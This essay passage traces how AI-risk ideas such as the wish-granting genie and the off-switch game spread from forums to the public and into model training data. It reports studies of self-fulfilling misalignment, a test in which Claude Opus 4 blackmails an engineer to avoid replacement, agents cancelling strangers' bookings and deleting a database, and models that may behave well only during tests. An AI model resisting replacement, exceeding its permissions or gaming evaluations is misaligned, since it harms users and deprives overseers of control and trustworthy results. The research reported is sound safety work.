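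In their example, a robot called Robbie is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel room for a woman called Harriet. Robbie thinks the room could be worth anything from −40 to +60 to her, with an average of +10. Doing nothing is worth 0. Robbie can also ask Harriet, who will either let it go ahead or switch it off. If every value in the range is equally likely, there is a 60 per cent chance that she wants the room, and in those cases it is worth 30 on average. The three choices are then worth:

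- Book without asking: 10
- Do nothing: 0
- Ask first: 0.6 × 30 = 18

Robbie does best by asking, because Harriet will stop it whenever booking the room would be a mistake. The researchers proved that a robot will generally prefer to let the person decide unless it is certain what she would choose. But the advantage depends on Harriet knowing what she wants. If she answered at random, asking would be worth only 5, and Robbie would do better to book the room. Russell counts people's irrational behaviour among the main difficulties.

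In the comments on Yudkowsky's wishes essay, Jiro had suggested much the same precaution of making a genie explain its plan before acting, but didn't explain why a powerful genie would comply. Russell's group supplied a reason, which is an advance on Jiro's version whether or not any of them had read it.

### Genies for the general reader

The wish has been a popular way to explain the problem to people outside the field. The 2020 article in Quanta Magazine begins by warning that people may not be careful enough about what they wish for. It tells the foolish-goal version of the paperclip story, with a robot programmed to make paperclips, and credits Bostrom. It then uses the idea to explain a product its readers already used, YouTube. The company wanted to maximize viewing time, and according to users and researchers, the site recommended increasingly extreme videos.

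In 2023 the YouTube channel Rational Animations turned Yudkowsky's 2007 blog post *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* into an animated film. The film opened a series on outer alignment, the problem of choosing the right goal. This is the most direct case, because viewers heard the post nearly word for word, with small changes that Yudkowsky approved.

In *AIs as Modern Genies* (2026), security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Raghavan draw on stories older than the forums. They begin with three recent incidents, including an AI agent that got somebody into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations. They compare such agents to the gods who granted Midas his wish, the enchanted broom and the golem of Prague, and they discuss Asimov but no forums. They also propose measuring a "genie coefficient", or how far an agent's actions depart from what the person meant.

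Their measure is more convincing than their explanation, which is that AI still can't grasp the unstated context of a request. Current models interpret most ordinary requests well, and an agent that cancels strangers' bookings may know that people would object. The measure is useful either way because it concerns only what the agent did.

The comments under the essay show how easily people reinvent the old proposals. One reader wants developers to put Asimov's Three Laws into AI agents. Another says that Midas should have wished for gold only when he touched a rock, or only when he shouted "SHAZAM!" while touching something. Ten years earlier, Russell had joked that a sensible robot would have offered Midas a magic word. A third suggestion, to tell the AI not to do anything a reasonable person wouldn't want, resembles Jiro's. These readers may have come across the earlier versions, but people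 can think of such ideas without reading a forum, so a resemblance between a forum post and a later article is weak evidence that one led to the other.

### Films or forums?

Far more people have seen a film about a dangerous robot than have read SL4. In *Our AI Overlord*, Jung traces most popular ideas about AI to either *Frankenstein* or Asimov. Asimov called the first pattern, in which a creation turns on its maker, the "Frankenstein complex". Jung argues that films have since repeated both patterns. For example, RoboCop has built-in directives, while HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey* escapes human control. The 2004 film *I, Robot* took little from Asimov's book except some names, but it introduced his laws of robotics to a new audience.

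Some readers' comments fit this account. One commenter on Schneier and Raghavan's essay reports seeing Disney's *Fantasia* when very young and remembering only the scene where the room fills with water. But Jung studied stories, not their viewers. A common fear may resemble a film because the film caused it, or because the film-makers chose a fear people already had.

Ordinary opinion polls don't settle the matter. The Future of Life Institute, which published Conn's article and campaigns for controls on AI, reported in October 2025 that three-quarters of American adults wanted strong regulation of AI development, but the figure doesn't show whether respondents were thinking of a robot uprising, a paperclip factory or their own jobs. A better survey would first ask people to describe how AI might go wrong, without giving examples, and then ask what they had watched and read. Someone who described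 a machine that hates people would probably have been influenced more by film. The idea of a machine that does exactly what it was told would be harder to trace, because a similar idea appears in *Fantasia*.

Film and television probably did more than the forums to shape the public's general picture of dangerous AI, because they reach so many people. Forum ideas more often reached the public second-hand, through books and journalism. Goertzel thought Bostrom's book might have helped prompt the warnings about AI from Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates in 2014 and 2015. Many more people heard about those warnings than read the book.

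### Forum arguments as training data

The newest route is through language models. In *pretraining*, the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet. That text includes stories and arguments about AI that misbehaves. A model could learn from them how an AI is supposed to act, then act that way when told it is an AI. Researchers call this *self-fulfilling misalignment*.

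Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test of the idea in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four models from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The models had 6.9 billion parameters each, which is small by current standards. The first model learned from ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers filtered out most discussion of AI and passages about evil machines such as HAL. The other two learned from ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of invented documents about AIs in difficult situations. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

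The researchers then gave the models 4,174 situations, each with one acceptable action and one harmful action that would help an AI keep its power or avoid being shut down. They had based 2,671 of these on articles, blog posts and interviews about AI safety, and written the invented documents around the same situations. The other 1,503 came from textbook material that the documents didn't cover. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action.

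| Training text | Situations from articles | Situations from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing discussion of AI helped, so the ordinary text was apparently doing some harm. Adding more stories of bad behaviour made little difference, and none in situations they didn't cover. Good examples had by far the largest effect. Many of them showed an AI considering the harmful action and rejecting it, which is hard to describe without mentioning what might go wrong.

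Tice and colleagues next trained all four models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model that had read good examples chose the harmful action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. Oddly, the model that had read extra stories of bad behaviour now did better than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that a model that has learned to recognise bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. When they added the bad examples only towards the end of pretraining, some of the harm lasted.

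The results measure answers to multiple-choice questions rather than actions, and the researchers could afford only one training run of each kind. The results also can't be attributed to forum posts in particular, because the filter removed fiction, news and research too, and nobody tested the forums separately. A mailing list archive of 20,000 messages of 300 words each would contain about 8 million tokens, less than a six-hundredth of the invented text that the researchers added. The old archives probably matter less than the later books, articles and stories that repeat their arguments.

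OpenAI tried the method on a larger model and found a much smaller effect. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), Korbak and colleagues took a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's older reasoning models. They trained one copy on 230,000 of the good documents and another on the same number of bad ones, and gave a third copy neither set. They then trained all three to reason through math and coding problems, with no safety training. On the multiple-choice questions, the copies still ranked in the expected order, but their scores were closer together. In tests where the copies acted as agents, their results did not differ significantly on average. In conversations, the copies trained on either set of documents behaved as well as the third copy or better.

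In both experiments, training a model on text about bad AI didn't reliably make it behave badly. One explanation is that any text about alignment, good or bad, teaches a model what the issue is. OpenAI also warns that the documents may teach models to recognise tests and behave well only during them. The company used one kind of document at one stage of training, so a different mixture or an earlier start might have a larger effect.

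Anthropic has made the strongest claim that science fiction influenced a real product. In a 2025 test, its model Claude Opus 4 learned that it was about to be replaced and could blackmail an engineer to prevent this. It did so in up to 96 per cent of runs, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026). Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic called a more extreme version, in which models could cause an executive's death, "extremely contrived" and even less likely than the blackmail scenario. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) now think that safety training based on ordinary chat left a gap, so that in an unfamiliar situation the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and did what it expected an AI in such a story to do. They think it "most likely" learned this from science fiction.

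They had some evidence. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as though it had stopped acting as its trained character. In one experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories of admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. Since Claude Haiku 4.5, no Claude model has blackmailed anyone in this test.

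Good stories can improve a model's behaviour even if bad stories didn't cause the problem. To show that they did, Anthropic would have to train a similar model without the science fiction. The company's public summary was less cautious than the research. Slashdot's *Anthropic Says 'Evil' Portrayals of AI Were Responsible For Claude's Blackmail Attempts* quotes the company as blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Slashdot's readers had discussed the campaign against Asimov's laws there 22 years earlier.

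Forum arguments might influence future systems more than existing ones. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) points out that most text about existing chatbots shows them behaving well, while discussions of superintelligence concentrate on misalignment. A model that saw itself as a superintelligence rather than an ordinary assistant would therefore have mostly warnings and few good examples to follow. If AI develops gradually, though, each generation should have the previous one as a more relevant example.

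Some people in the AI safety community want website owners to stop AI companies from collecting such discussions. Others fear that critics will use the research to blame the people who gave the warnings. In *Better Bedtime Stories for AI*, Finn (2026) regrets that people have given AI models thousands of frightening stories about AI. In the experiments, good examples did far more than filtering, which suggests that writing better stories would help more than deleting the old ones.

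### Who set the agenda

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, who have studied the AI safety community, argue that a small, like-minded group set its agenda and drew attention away from harms that AI was already causing. The routes described here support the first part of this criticism, since the same few people keep appearing in them as posters, founders and authors. A few donors mattered too. Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, funded the research grants that Conn's article publicized, and Open Philanthropy gave Russell more than $5.5 million for a new centre.

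Goertzel, who knew the group from the inside, recalled hearing many times that Yudkowsky might be the only person alive clever enough to make AI friendly. He thought both Bostrom and Yudkowsky leaned towards leaving advanced AI to a small elite, perhaps working in secret. He also accused them of presenting arguments that a disaster was possible as though they showed it was likely. That distinction is sound, though Goertzel was building such systems himself and had reason to resist restrictions on them.

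Another criticism, made in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), is that tales of machines that want to survive and manipulate us reveal more about us than about language models. That may explain why the stories are popular, but not why an AI agent deleted a company's database and all its backups in April 2026 while trying to finish a routine job.

Such incidents are the best reply to the critics. Machines that carry out tasks in ways nobody wanted are now a practical problem, and the YouTube example shows that the same reasoning can help explain existing harms. But this doesn't answer the whole complaint, because a group can be right about one danger and still leave others with too little money and attention. Hibbard's worry that rich owners would use an obedient machine to dominate everyone else, for instance, got much less discussion than his smiley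 faces. Schneier and Raghavan's conclusion would suit many of the critics. They write that people don't need to understand how AI works to have a say in what it does, just as they don't need to have studied molecular biology to have a view on drug prices.
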